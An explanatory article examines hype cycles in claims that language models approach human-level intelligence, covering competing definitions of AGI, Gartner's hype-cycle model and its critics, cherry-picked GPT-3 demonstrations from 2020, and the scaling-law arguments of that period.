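# Hype cycles in claims that language models are approaching human-level intelligence

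## What a hype cycle is, and what is meant by human-level AI

A hype cycle is a rise in expectations about a technology, followed by disappointment and then a recovery. Claims that language models are approaching human-level intelligence have gone through several such cycles since 2020, when the company OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a program that could write fluent text on almost any subject. Companies, researchers and journalists have presented one model after another as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability. Each time, others have called the claim exaggerated. By September 2026, OpenAI was saying that AGI might have arrived, or be close, with its new model Astra, the science journalist George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

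Hype means public claims or expectations that go beyond the evidence available at the time. A claim can be hype and still come true. For example, someone who announces in January that it will rain on a particular day in June has no good evidence for the claim, even if it does rain.

### Language models, prompts and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict the next piece of text. During training, software gives the network a passage, compares its prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the values to make that word more likely. The trained model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, and they can connect it to software that lets it search, calculate or run programs.

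Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that predicting words is a special task because doing it well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities along the way. Musser points out that these abilities can be separated in people, since brain damage can take away someone's language and leave their arithmetic and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

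A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. It may be a question, a set of instructions, a long document or a few worked examples. Small changes in wording can change the answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts. Anyone judging a striking output therefore needs to know what the prompt was and how many other outputs the user threw away.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. It leaves less room to pick flattering examples. Its best-known weakness is that test questions can end up in the training data. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a competition built around one benchmark, described a subtler version of this problem. It argued that the leading models of the time reasoned well only where their training had covered the relevant knowledge, so a high score could reflect familiarity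 with a type of problem even if the model had never seen the exact questions.

### Three definitions of AGI

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported it as the company's new mission. It is demanding, since a system must outperform people without much supervision, but it is also vague. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and whether a system qualifies would depend on which is meant. A system confined to a computer might never qualify if nursing and bricklaying count, though the definition would be much easier to meet if it covered only desk work. The charter doesn't explain how to settle these questions. Eight years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman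 (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone in *Our principles* but did not define the term.

A second definition leaves out economic value and describes AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a person can do. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives a stricter wording, "any intellectual function a human can achieve". The definition includes tasks that nobody is paid to do, such as following the plot of a film or learning a card game from a friend, but excludes manual work. The system only has to match people. The word "almost" prevents a single silly failure from disqualifying a system, but somebody then has to decide which failures matter. The definition also leaves unclear which person the system should match, and an average adult and a leading specialist in each field are very different standards.

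The third definition, from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, is that AGI is a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. ARC Prize is a foundation that runs tests of AI reasoning, and its definition comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet. Chollet measured intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand ("priors"), how much relevant new information it received ("experience") and how hard it was to generalise to the task. By this measure, if two players start with the same knowledge and one needs ten rounds of a game to reach a standard that the other reaches after ten million, the first is far more intelligent, even though they are now equally skilled.

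ARC Prize rejects definitions based on economic value because, it argues, developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at any particular task, which hides how well a system copes with tasks nobody prepared it for. Its benchmark, ARC-AGI, therefore leaves out language and specialist knowledge and relies on abilities that people have at birth or pick up very early in life. The foundation says that this is the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence, a claim that depends on accepting its definition of general intelligence.

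In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) added a more practical version, under which AGI will have arrived once nobody can find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. This isn't quite equivalent, because a developer might close the last gaps by sheer volume of training, without the system learning as efficiently as a person. Whether anyone finds such tasks also depends partly on how hard people look.

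An imaginary system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. A company trains it on the records of millions of accountants, lawyers, programmers and warehouse workers, and gives it capable robots to control. It does most paid work better than people do, with little supervision, so it meets OpenAI's definition. Then a new kind of job appears, with no records to train on. A human recruit learns the job in a week, but the system needs a hundred thousand worked examples, so it fails ARC Prize's definition. Whether it meets the second definition depends on how much the word "almost" excludes, because learning an unfamiliar job in a week is itself a cognitive task that people can do.

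Researchers disagree along these lines. Joscha Bach, an early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet, and would learn better than people do after reading far less. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

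"General" and "human-level" refer to different things. Musser separates the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" for something both broad and superhuman, which researchers used to call superintelligence. Ben Goertzel, another early advocate, considers the human level an arbitrary point on the scale. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" has little meaning unless the forecaster specifies which kind of AGI.

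### Gartner's curve and the evidence for it

The phrase "hype cycle" comes from Gartner, a technology consultancy whose analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first chart in 1995. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Workforce Transformation, 2025* (2025) describes five phases. An "Innovation Trigger", such as a breakthrough or a product launch, gets people talking. Interest climbs to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations", where there is more hype than proof. In the "Trough of Disillusionment", the excitement wears off and early users report poor performance and low returns. On the "Slope of Enlightenment", some of them begin to see benefits and others work out how to adapt the technology. At the "Plateau of Productivity", the technology becomes mainstream. The chart's vertical axis shows expectations, and its horizontal axis shows the time over which the technology proves its value. Gartner says that the cycle often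 takes three to five years and that some technologies drop out before reaching the plateau.

Fenn meant the chart as a warning to buyers. In interviews for *After Hype*, a study of the technology industry by the Edinburgh researchers Neil Pollock and Williams, Fenn described the chart's original message as "adopter beware", but also warned that companies could risk their survival by moving too late. The book's chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* traces how the chart later became a tool for timing investments. For example, a company might buy a technology just as it left the trough to get ahead of more timid competitors.

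Using the curve in that way assumes that real technologies follow it. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's charts for the energy and utility sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. For three of these, tidal power, photovoltaic generation and a method of generating electricity from gasified coal, they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticized the method and recommended that Gartner base it on a mathematical model so that it could quantify its analyses. However, news and search counts measure attention, which isn't the same as expectation, since a scandal also produces many articles and searches. Gartner calls the chart an "objective map", but in the small print on the same page it describes its publications as opinions.

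Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's technology databases and again found results that did not fit Gartner's reports. Steinert worked on both papers and both rely on Gartner's own data, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, give the critics stronger support because they used different material, case studies of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They found that the pattern of hype varied a lot between fields, and that a field's ability to survive disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another. For instance, a single product might fail while people keep their faith in the field as a whole. Three case studies are enough to show that no pattern is universal,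 though too few to establish which pattern is usual.

The curve also cannot predict whether a technology in the trough will recover, because one that recovers is said to have followed the curve and one that never does is said to have "fallen off" it. Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* placed generative AI, the category that includes language models, in the trough. That is a judgement about what businesses think they are getting from the products. It is weak evidence of how capable the next model will be, since a firm could easily be fed up with its customer-service chatbot in the same month that a laboratory built something far better.

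A looser version of the idea survives, in which expectations rise, disappointment follows and sometimes there is a recovery, with no fixed timetable. People can also revive hype after it has faded, which is why Belsunces Gonçalves objects to the single path in Gartner's chart. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises, such as those about AGI, that lie so far in the future that nobody can check them now.

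### How promises change what gets built

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about technology can affect what it predicts. A branch of sociology called the sociology of expectations studies this effect. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) proposed that researchers stop trying to predict the future and instead study how people use statements about it, in the present, to "marshal resources, coordinate activities and manage uncertainty".

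Suppose a laboratory announces that a machine with general intelligence is ten years away. Investors who believe it put up money. Engineers who might have gone elsewhere apply for jobs there, rival firms start similar projects to keep up, and chip makers plan for the extra demand. The laboratory can now try things it could not afford before, but its backers expect the kind of results it promised, which pushes its work in some directions and away from others. Ten years later, more of the promised technology exists than if the laboratory had made no announcement.

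Altman gives a real example when he explains why OpenAI has been "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" (compute means computing power). He attributes the purchases, and much else that looks odd about the company, to its belief in a future of universal prosperity. The spending is based on that expectation, and the computing power it buys might help to fulfil it.

Brown and Michael caution that promises do not determine outcomes, and that many predicted futures never arrived. They studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people, which supporters hoped would provide a convenient supply of organs. Enthusiasm did not change the two main risks, which were that the human body would reject the tissue and that animal diseases would cross into patients. Promoters in such fields need to talk up the promise to attract support, but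 if they go too far, the disappointment damages their reputations and drives investors away.

Brown and Michael also describe how people tend to revise their memory of what they expected so that it fits what happened. A researcher who was sure that a machine would fail may later remember having had doubts only about the date. Anyone studying old predictions can avoid this problem by going back to what people said at the time.

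*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype* argues that industry analysts can make informed judgements about which promises are more plausible, even though they cannot verify a promise about the future. This challenges the view of many scholars that nobody can tell hype from substance until the outcome is known. The chapter concedes that the effect of these judgements on companies' decisions still needs testing, and analysts make their living from them, which is a reason for some caution. But the basic point seems right, because anyone can ask how much evidence an author has for a claim on the day it is announced, even though only time can settle whether it will come true.

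### Earlier booms

AI went through hype cycles before language models existed. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, and told readers that they were about to witness the birth of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning, Massive Computers Said George Harrison* quotes the New York Times headline from that July, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The machine, the Mark I, was a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images. Rosenblatt had nothing like the evidence he needed for his claim, but some decades later neural networks did recognise faces and street scenes, and language models are neural networks too. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that within twenty years machines would be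 capable of doing any work a man can do. They were nowhere near it in 1985. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in a report published in 1973 and found that no part of it had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. British support for AI then shrank. Lighthill was largely right about the results up to 1973, though they did not settle what later methods would achieve. During another slump in the 1990s, Goertzel and a few others who still wanted to build thinking machines gathered under the name AGI. Goertzel told Musser that most people at the time regarded such talk as crazy.

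### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to each episode since 2020. The first is what people claimed. The exact words matter because headlines often turn "a step towards" AGI into "the arrival of" AGI. The date and the speaker's definition of AGI matter too. A sceptic's statement that language models will never be able to do something is also a claim and needs the same scrutiny.

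The second question is what the people making the claim showed, which might be a few paragraphs of text, a filmed demonstration, a test score or a proof that others could check. The third is how they selected or measured it. Ten impressive answers are stronger evidence if the model gave only ten than if someone picked them from a thousand. How much a test score means depends on who set the test, whether the questions were in the training data and how much help the model had.

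The last question is whether other people could later repeat the result, whether anyone corrected it, and whether the forecast came true. The answer cannot replace the answers to the earlier questions. A forecast based on only a few selected examples was hype even if it came true, and a sceptic who turned out to be wrong may still have read the evidence available at the time correctly.

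## The GPT-3 demonstrations of 2020

The excitement over GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 followed a scare over its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable values, and was trained on eight million web pages. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" as the reason. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news articles, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It published a much smaller version instead, and said it was not sure this was the right decision.

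Journalists shortened this to the claim that OpenAI had thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and the label persisted. When OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, ITPro's *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’* applied it to GPT-3, although the model OpenAI had withheld was GPT-2.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, so that it and outside researchers could look for harm before each step. The smallest came out in February 2019 and the full model in November. Withholding the full model could only delay access to one like it, because by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In research at Cornell University, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles to imitate how a propagandist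 would work.

By November 2019, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2, although its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, covered the period up to spring 2020. The researchers had monitored forums where people discuss disinformation and computer fraud, and found some discussion of using language models, usually after press coverage, but no successful attempts. Because skilled groups don't plan in public forums, the researchers also consulted professional threat analysts, who had noticed no change either. The fear of misuse in 2019 exceeded what GPT-2 could do for a criminal, though OpenAI had only ever described misuse as a possibility.

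OpenAI also explained how it had picked the sample texts in its announcement. It usually took "a few tries to get a good sample", and on familiar subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings* about half of the outputs were reasonable. In a footnote, OpenAI admitted to "some meta-cherry-picking", since staff had chosen the published samples by hand. Few people who posted GPT-3 examples the next year disclosed as much.

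### From a paper to a flood of tweets

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper at the end of May 2020 with little publicity. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Before GPT-3, developers usually had to train a language model further on thousands of examples to make it do a particular job. With GPT-3, a few examples in the prompt were often enough. A user could enter three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence, and let the model continue the pattern. Researchers call this few-shot learning.

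The paper also contained a better test of GPT-3's writing than any of the demonstrations that made it famous. Brown and colleagues took the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. A program chose the outputs so that the researchers couldn't pick flattering ones. They then showed around 80 Americans a mixture of these and the real articles and asked which were which. People got 52% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They got 86% right when the fakes came from a deliberately bad model.

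"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, described the model's weaknesses. Over longer passages, GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence. It had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge. The researchers promised to publish 500 unselected samples of the model's output.

On 11 June OpenAI opened a private trial of GPT-3. Users sent prompts over the internet through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, while the model stayed on OpenAI's computers. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld a text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one. OpenAI (2020) replied that it could cut off customers who misused an API but could not take back a model it had published. It also wanted the revenue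 to pay for its research.

In mid-July OpenAI gave more people access to GPT-3, and they began to post what they had made with it. The developer Arram Sabeti tweeted, "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future," which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* treated as typical of the response. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* listed a search engine, a design tool, simulated conversations with historical figures, and an essay by GPT-3 on why it was the biggest thing since blockchain.

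OpenAI did little of GPT-3's publicity itself. Delip Rao (2020), in *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, suggested that the company had given trusted people early access so that their videos would become "billboards" for the product. Most of the early videos Rao saw seemed to come from alumni of Y Combinator, a start-up programme, though Rao had no figures to confirm this. Rao also thought that many new users posted screenshots mainly to show that they had access.

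### Web pages from a description

Sharif Shameem, co-founder of the small start-up Debuild, posted the example that did the most to start the rush. His program sent GPT-3 a description of a web page, and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. Business Insider reported that in one case he typed "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons", along with the buttons' labels, and a copy of Google's home page appeared. A few days later he announced that he had made a working app the same way.

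Viewers saw a request and a successful result, but could not see how many other requests had failed. People who posted demonstrations often hid the full prompt, which might include worked examples of the task. Google's home page was also an easy test. It is one of the most familiar pages on the web, so GPT-3 might have been reproducing code from its training data, and drawing a search box is much easier than building a search engine.

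Some of Shameem's other requests were better tests. One asked for five buttons, each with a random colour and a number between 1 and 10, rather than for a well-known page. The code produced for requests like this often worked, sometimes after small repairs. It was also easier to check than an essay, because one could run it and look at the page.

Shameem had a product to promote, and he followed the video with a sign-up form for it. However, he told Business Insider that the tool would, if anything, increase the number of programmers.

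### A blog about productivity

Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, wanted to show that GPT-3 could pass for a human writer. He did not have access to the model, so he asked a doctoral student with access to run his prompts. Porr wrote a headline and an introduction for each post, chose the best of several continuations by GPT-3, and published it almost unedited on a blog under the name Adolos. His first post, "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking", reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Porr then revealed what he had done. The blog had received 26,000 views in its first week, and he reported that only one person had written to ask whether the posts were machine-generated.

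News outlets presented this as proof that GPT-3 had fooled thousands of people. TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) examined the forum discussion and found much weaker evidence. The post had 198 points and 71 comments, but only one of the 22 comment threads expressed approval of the article's argument. Most commenters shared their own experiences of being unproductive, and some debated the headline, which Porr had written. A view showed only that someone had clicked on that headline. Several commenters guessed that GPT-3 was the author. Other users downvoted one of them, perhaps because the comment interrupted a conversation they were enjoying.

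Porr had also chosen the subject to suit the model. He explained that GPT-3 was good at "beautiful language that touches emotion, not hard logic and rational thinking", and self-help requires little logic. In one of the weaker posts, the narrator describes a friend's time at a Marine boot camp and later turns out to have been there too.

A TechTalks article suggested that Porr had edited more than he admitted, because one paragraph began "Since I've started this blog" and GPT-3 had no information about where its text would appear. This is a weak argument, since the phrase is common on blogs and a model trained on the web could easily produce it. But the article was right that others would have needed the full prompts and settings to repeat the experiment.

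Porr's conclusion that readers have trouble recognising GPT-3's prose was largely correct, at least for short texts. The evidence comes from a controlled test that Brown and colleagues had published two months earlier.

### The Guardian essay

On 8 September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The text, generated by GPT-3, included an assurance that the model had no desire to wipe out humans. People shared the piece more than 46,000 times within three days, according to Tobitt (2020), in *Guardian opinion editor was ‘blown away’ by AI-written comment piece*. Tobitt interviewed Amana Fontanella-Khan, the editor who had commissioned it.

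Fontanella-Khan and Porr instructed GPT-3 to write about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and gave it an opening in which the narrator introduces itself as an AI and promises not to destroy humanity. So the people who wrote the prompt supplied the reassuring message, which many readers took as the interesting part. Porr generated eight essays. Fontanella-Khan combined what she considered the most thought-provoking parts, cutting lines and reordering some paragraphs. TechTalks' *The Guardian’s GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI* (2020) gives the length of the published piece as a little over 1,100 words, cut from about 4,000 words of output.

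The Guardian disclosed all this in a note below the article, but it did not publish the eight originals or mark the edits. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) suggested that the editors had thrown away a lot of incomprehensible text. Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that any one of the essays "would have been fine" by itself. Without the originals, readers could not tell who was right. The science writer Martin Robbins compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers had composed *Hamlet*. The comparison is unfair, because the editors kept more than a quarter of what GPT-3 wrote and all eight essays answered the same brief.

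Fontanella-Khan defended the editing by saying she had treated GPT-3 like any other contributor, whose work an editor would also cut and rearrange. But as TechTalks objected, editors don't normally ask a contributor for eight versions and splice them together. The editing also hid the weaknesses that mattered most. GPT-3 tended to repeat itself and lose its way over longer passages, and an editor who deletes repetitions and reorders paragraphs fixes those faults. RMIT, an Australian university, told readers of an explainer that they might be astonished at how coherent and consistent the essay was, but some of that coherence came from Fontanella-Khan's editing.

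She described the piece to Tobitt as representative of "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be", which was fair but very different from the headline.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that one output in 20 is striking. Someone who draws 50 independent outputs has about a 92% chance of getting at least one striking output, because the chance that none is striking is 0.95^50, or about 8%. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are striking and n is the number of independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

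Max Woolf, a programmer who had built tools for GPT-2, gave a rare estimate of p. He had both models write humorous tweets in his own style and judged that 30–40% of GPT-3's were usable, against 5–10% of GPT-2's. The formula then gives the following chances of finding at least one usable tweet:

| Share of tweets that are usable | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (GPT-2, low estimate) | 5% | 40% | 92% |
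| 10% (GPT-2, high estimate) | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 30% (GPT-3, low estimate) | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 40% (GPT-3, high estimate) | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

After 50 attempts, someone using either model would almost certainly have a good tweet to show. A reader who saw only that tweet could not tell which model was better, even though GPT-3 succeeded several times as often. Woolf's figures come from one person's judgement of one kind of joke, so they don't carry over to essays or code. Outputs from the same prompt also tend to be similar, so the true chances are somewhat lower than those in the table.

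Selection happens even when nobody intends it. If one output in a thousand is astonishing and users produce 5,000 outputs, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one is astonishing. The person who gets it posts it and others share it, while the rest go unshared. Many of those involved understood this at the time. In July 2020, the venture capital firm a16z introduced a podcast about GPT-3 by calling the examples in circulation "cherrypicked!"

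The same arithmetic applies to failures. When the developer Kevin Lacker quizzed GPT-3, he got the answer that a pencil is heavier than a toaster, which also spread. Someone who asks enough odd questions will get an absurd reply from a model that is usually right. A collection of blunders proves that a model can blunder, but neither it nor a collection of successes shows how often the model is wrong.

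How much the success rate matters depends on the use. Woolf pointed out that a product that fails 60–70% of the time is no good to customers. A writer who wants one good joke, however, can read three and keep the best, whereas GPT-2 would have required reading ten to twenty. Rao argued that GPT-3's real value in 2020 might lie in working with a person in this way, and advised treating the videos as an upper limit on what the technology could do at the time.

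### Altman's tweet and the problem of access

On 19 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He added that AI was going to change the world but that GPT-3 was "just a very early glimpse", according to Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World*. Altman was still promoting AI as a field, but his comment about the hype was accurate, and he made it while the publicity was helping OpenAI.

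Few outside researchers could get the access they needed to judge how far to discount the demonstrations. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, used a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3 to generate the model's reply to philosophers' essays about it. He told readers that he had cherry-picked in two ways, first by replacing some sentences with later attempts and then by sharing only the two most interesting replies. He said a serious assessment would require the API, many trials of each task and no cherry-picking.

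Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, had repeatedly asked for access to GPT-3 but still had none when Synced reported on the matter. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis still published a set of tests that summer, in which one of GPT-3's responses implied that drinking grape juice would kill you.

When Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's head of AI, complained that a tweet generator using GPT-3 produced offensive sentences, Altman replied that such risks were a large part of why OpenAI was starting with a limited trial. OpenAI set up a programme for academics, but reported that by September it had admitted only "a very limited number of researchers" while tens of thousands applied. It was giving priority to work on fairness. Limits on access can reduce misuse, but in the summer of 2020 they also meant that enthusiastic developers could publish examples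 faster than independent researchers could measure how typical those examples were.

### What became of the abilities

GPT-3 soon had customers. OpenAI licensed the model to Microsoft in September 2020, and by March 2021 more than 300 apps were using it to produce an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3*. Tech Brew had said in July 2020 that GPT-3 could be "overhyped and a step change in AI at the same time" and would probably find commercial uses in writing, design, programming and customer service, a forecast that has held up well.

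Porr's trick later became common. *Content authored by ChatGPT front pages* describes another machine-written article that reached the front page of Hacker News, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. This time, one reader remarked on the stilted, repetitive prose, another ran it through a detector, and the poster confessed.

Of the abilities demonstrated in 2020, writing code from a plain description, as in Shameem's video, has developed furthest. In 2026 people routinely get working software this way, including many who cannot program. The systems can also run the code, read the error messages and try again, so they now filter out many of the bad attempts that GPT-3's users had to reject by hand.

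## What GPT-3 was taken to show about human-level intelligence

The demonstrations of 2020 set off a larger argument about whether a much bigger version of GPT-3 would think as well as a person. Few of those who took the question seriously believed that GPT-3 itself did. *Philosophers On GPT-3* (Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues) collected nine philosophers' reactions that July. In her contribution, Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, wrote that the model was far from human level on most tasks. People disagreed about the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and how much further it could go.

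### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made a detailed optimistic case in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. It starts with GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score beat every specially trained model that, like GPT-3, could not look anything up. Larger models also tended to gain more from the examples. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, so Branwen concluded that the ability to learn from examples had come from size and varied data.

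GPT-3's error in predicting text had also fallen about as far as earlier measurements implied it would. Branwen had expected the gains to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, but they had not. Branwen estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million to train and that a model with trillions of parameters would cost $10–100 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a government or a large technology company.

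None of this shows that the trend leads to human-level intelligence, so Branwen relies on an argument about what a model still has to learn as its predictions improve. Early in training, it learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together and how grammar works. Each step removes a large part of the error. The remaining mistakes are rarer and harder to fix, such as writing that ice cream in a freezer will melt, or describing someone as alive and then as dead ten sentences later. To avoid all of them, a model would have to keep track of people and objects, know how the world works and follow an argument. Branwen asks how anyone could say that a model didn't understand if it could predict any text as well as a person can.

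Branwen calls this view the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers find a network design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge as the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen thought that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, believed only a weak version, in which size matters but researchers still have to invent the right components one by one.

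The argument describes an ideal predictor, but training might never produce one. Branwen had not found the argument convincing before GPT-3 and lists several ways it could fail. There might not be enough text in the world to teach the rarest kinds of reasoning. The network might use its extra capacity to memorise facts, or its design might hit a ceiling. GPT-3 was good evidence against an early ceiling, but it couldn't rule out a later one. Branwen bet that the trend would continue. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a meeting about GPT-3, records that several participants also expected it to continue in much larger models.

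### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), mostly at OpenAI, reported the earlier measurements in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted text that was not in its training data.

Their measure of error, called the loss, is based on the probabilities the model gives, at each point in a text, to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), which is about what GPT-2 scored.

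Kaplan and colleagues found that, for models with plenty of data that they trained until improvement stopped, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The constant cancels when one loss is divided by the other, which leaves:

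L(GPT-3) / L(GPT-2) = (1/117)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

Under the law, GPT-3's loss should be about 30% lower. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by only 5%, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a larger figure, saying that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. This seems to mix units, since the 3.3 is in bits (base-2 logarithms) and the 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In the same units as the 1.73, GPT-2's loss was 2.3, so the fall was about 25%, roughly in line with the law. The correction strengthens Branwen's case. Branwen estimated that a successor trained with a thousand times as much computing power would cut GPT-3's loss by nearly 30%. If a fall of 25% was enough to turn GPT-2 into GPT-3, another of that size could matter a great deal.

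But the law does not predict which abilities a model will have. The loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about a woman called Janelle in which a model must choose between "he" and "she". Always choosing correctly instead of guessing would lower the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the difference. Memorising more football results could lower the loss by the same amount.

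*Imitating Imitation*, an online essay on GPT-3, takes an example from OpenAI's own results. A 13-billion-parameter version of the model got about 10% of three-digit sums right, while the full GPT-3 got 80.2% of the additions and 94.2% of the subtractions. Kaplan's formula implies an 18% lower loss for the larger model, but nobody could have predicted from that figure that it would be able to add. The essay's answer to Branwen's question about what a still larger model would learn was "I don't know."

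Kaplan and colleagues wrote that a smooth fall in the loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss made models better at useful tasks. Brown and colleagues found that performance improved fairly smoothly with model size on many tasks, but not all. For instance, GPT-3 still struggled to judge whether one sentence followed from another.

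The law also cannot hold forever, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Kaplan's team calculated that two of their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters and 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a million billion calculations a second.) They described this point as many orders of magnitude away. Within months, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 with 3,640 petaflop/s-days, more than a third of the computing at which they expected the contradiction. Anyone extending the law much beyond GPT-3 was therefore applying it past the point where Kaplan's team expected it to fail.

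Part of the law needed revision. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model about five times larger but use only twice as much data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, and that a smaller model trained on more text could beat a much larger one. Scaling still worked, but the number of parameters was a poor guide to a model's quality.

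### Chalmers's "mindless path"

David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, was more cautious in his contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3*. He wrote that the model suggested "a potential mindless path" to AGI, a term he used to mean general ability across many fields. He considered the training mindless because it only analyses the statistics of language. But he argued that doing this really well requires some of the capacities of general intelligence, and he saw "glimmers" of them in GPT-3.

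One of his examples was a type of puzzle he had worked on as a graduate student: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *iijjkk* change to? His fellow student Melanie Mitchell had spent years writing a program, Copycat, to solve such puzzles. When Mitchell tried them on GPT-3, it gave reasonable answers such as *iijjll*. Copycat was still better, but nobody had designed GPT-3 to solve these puzzles.

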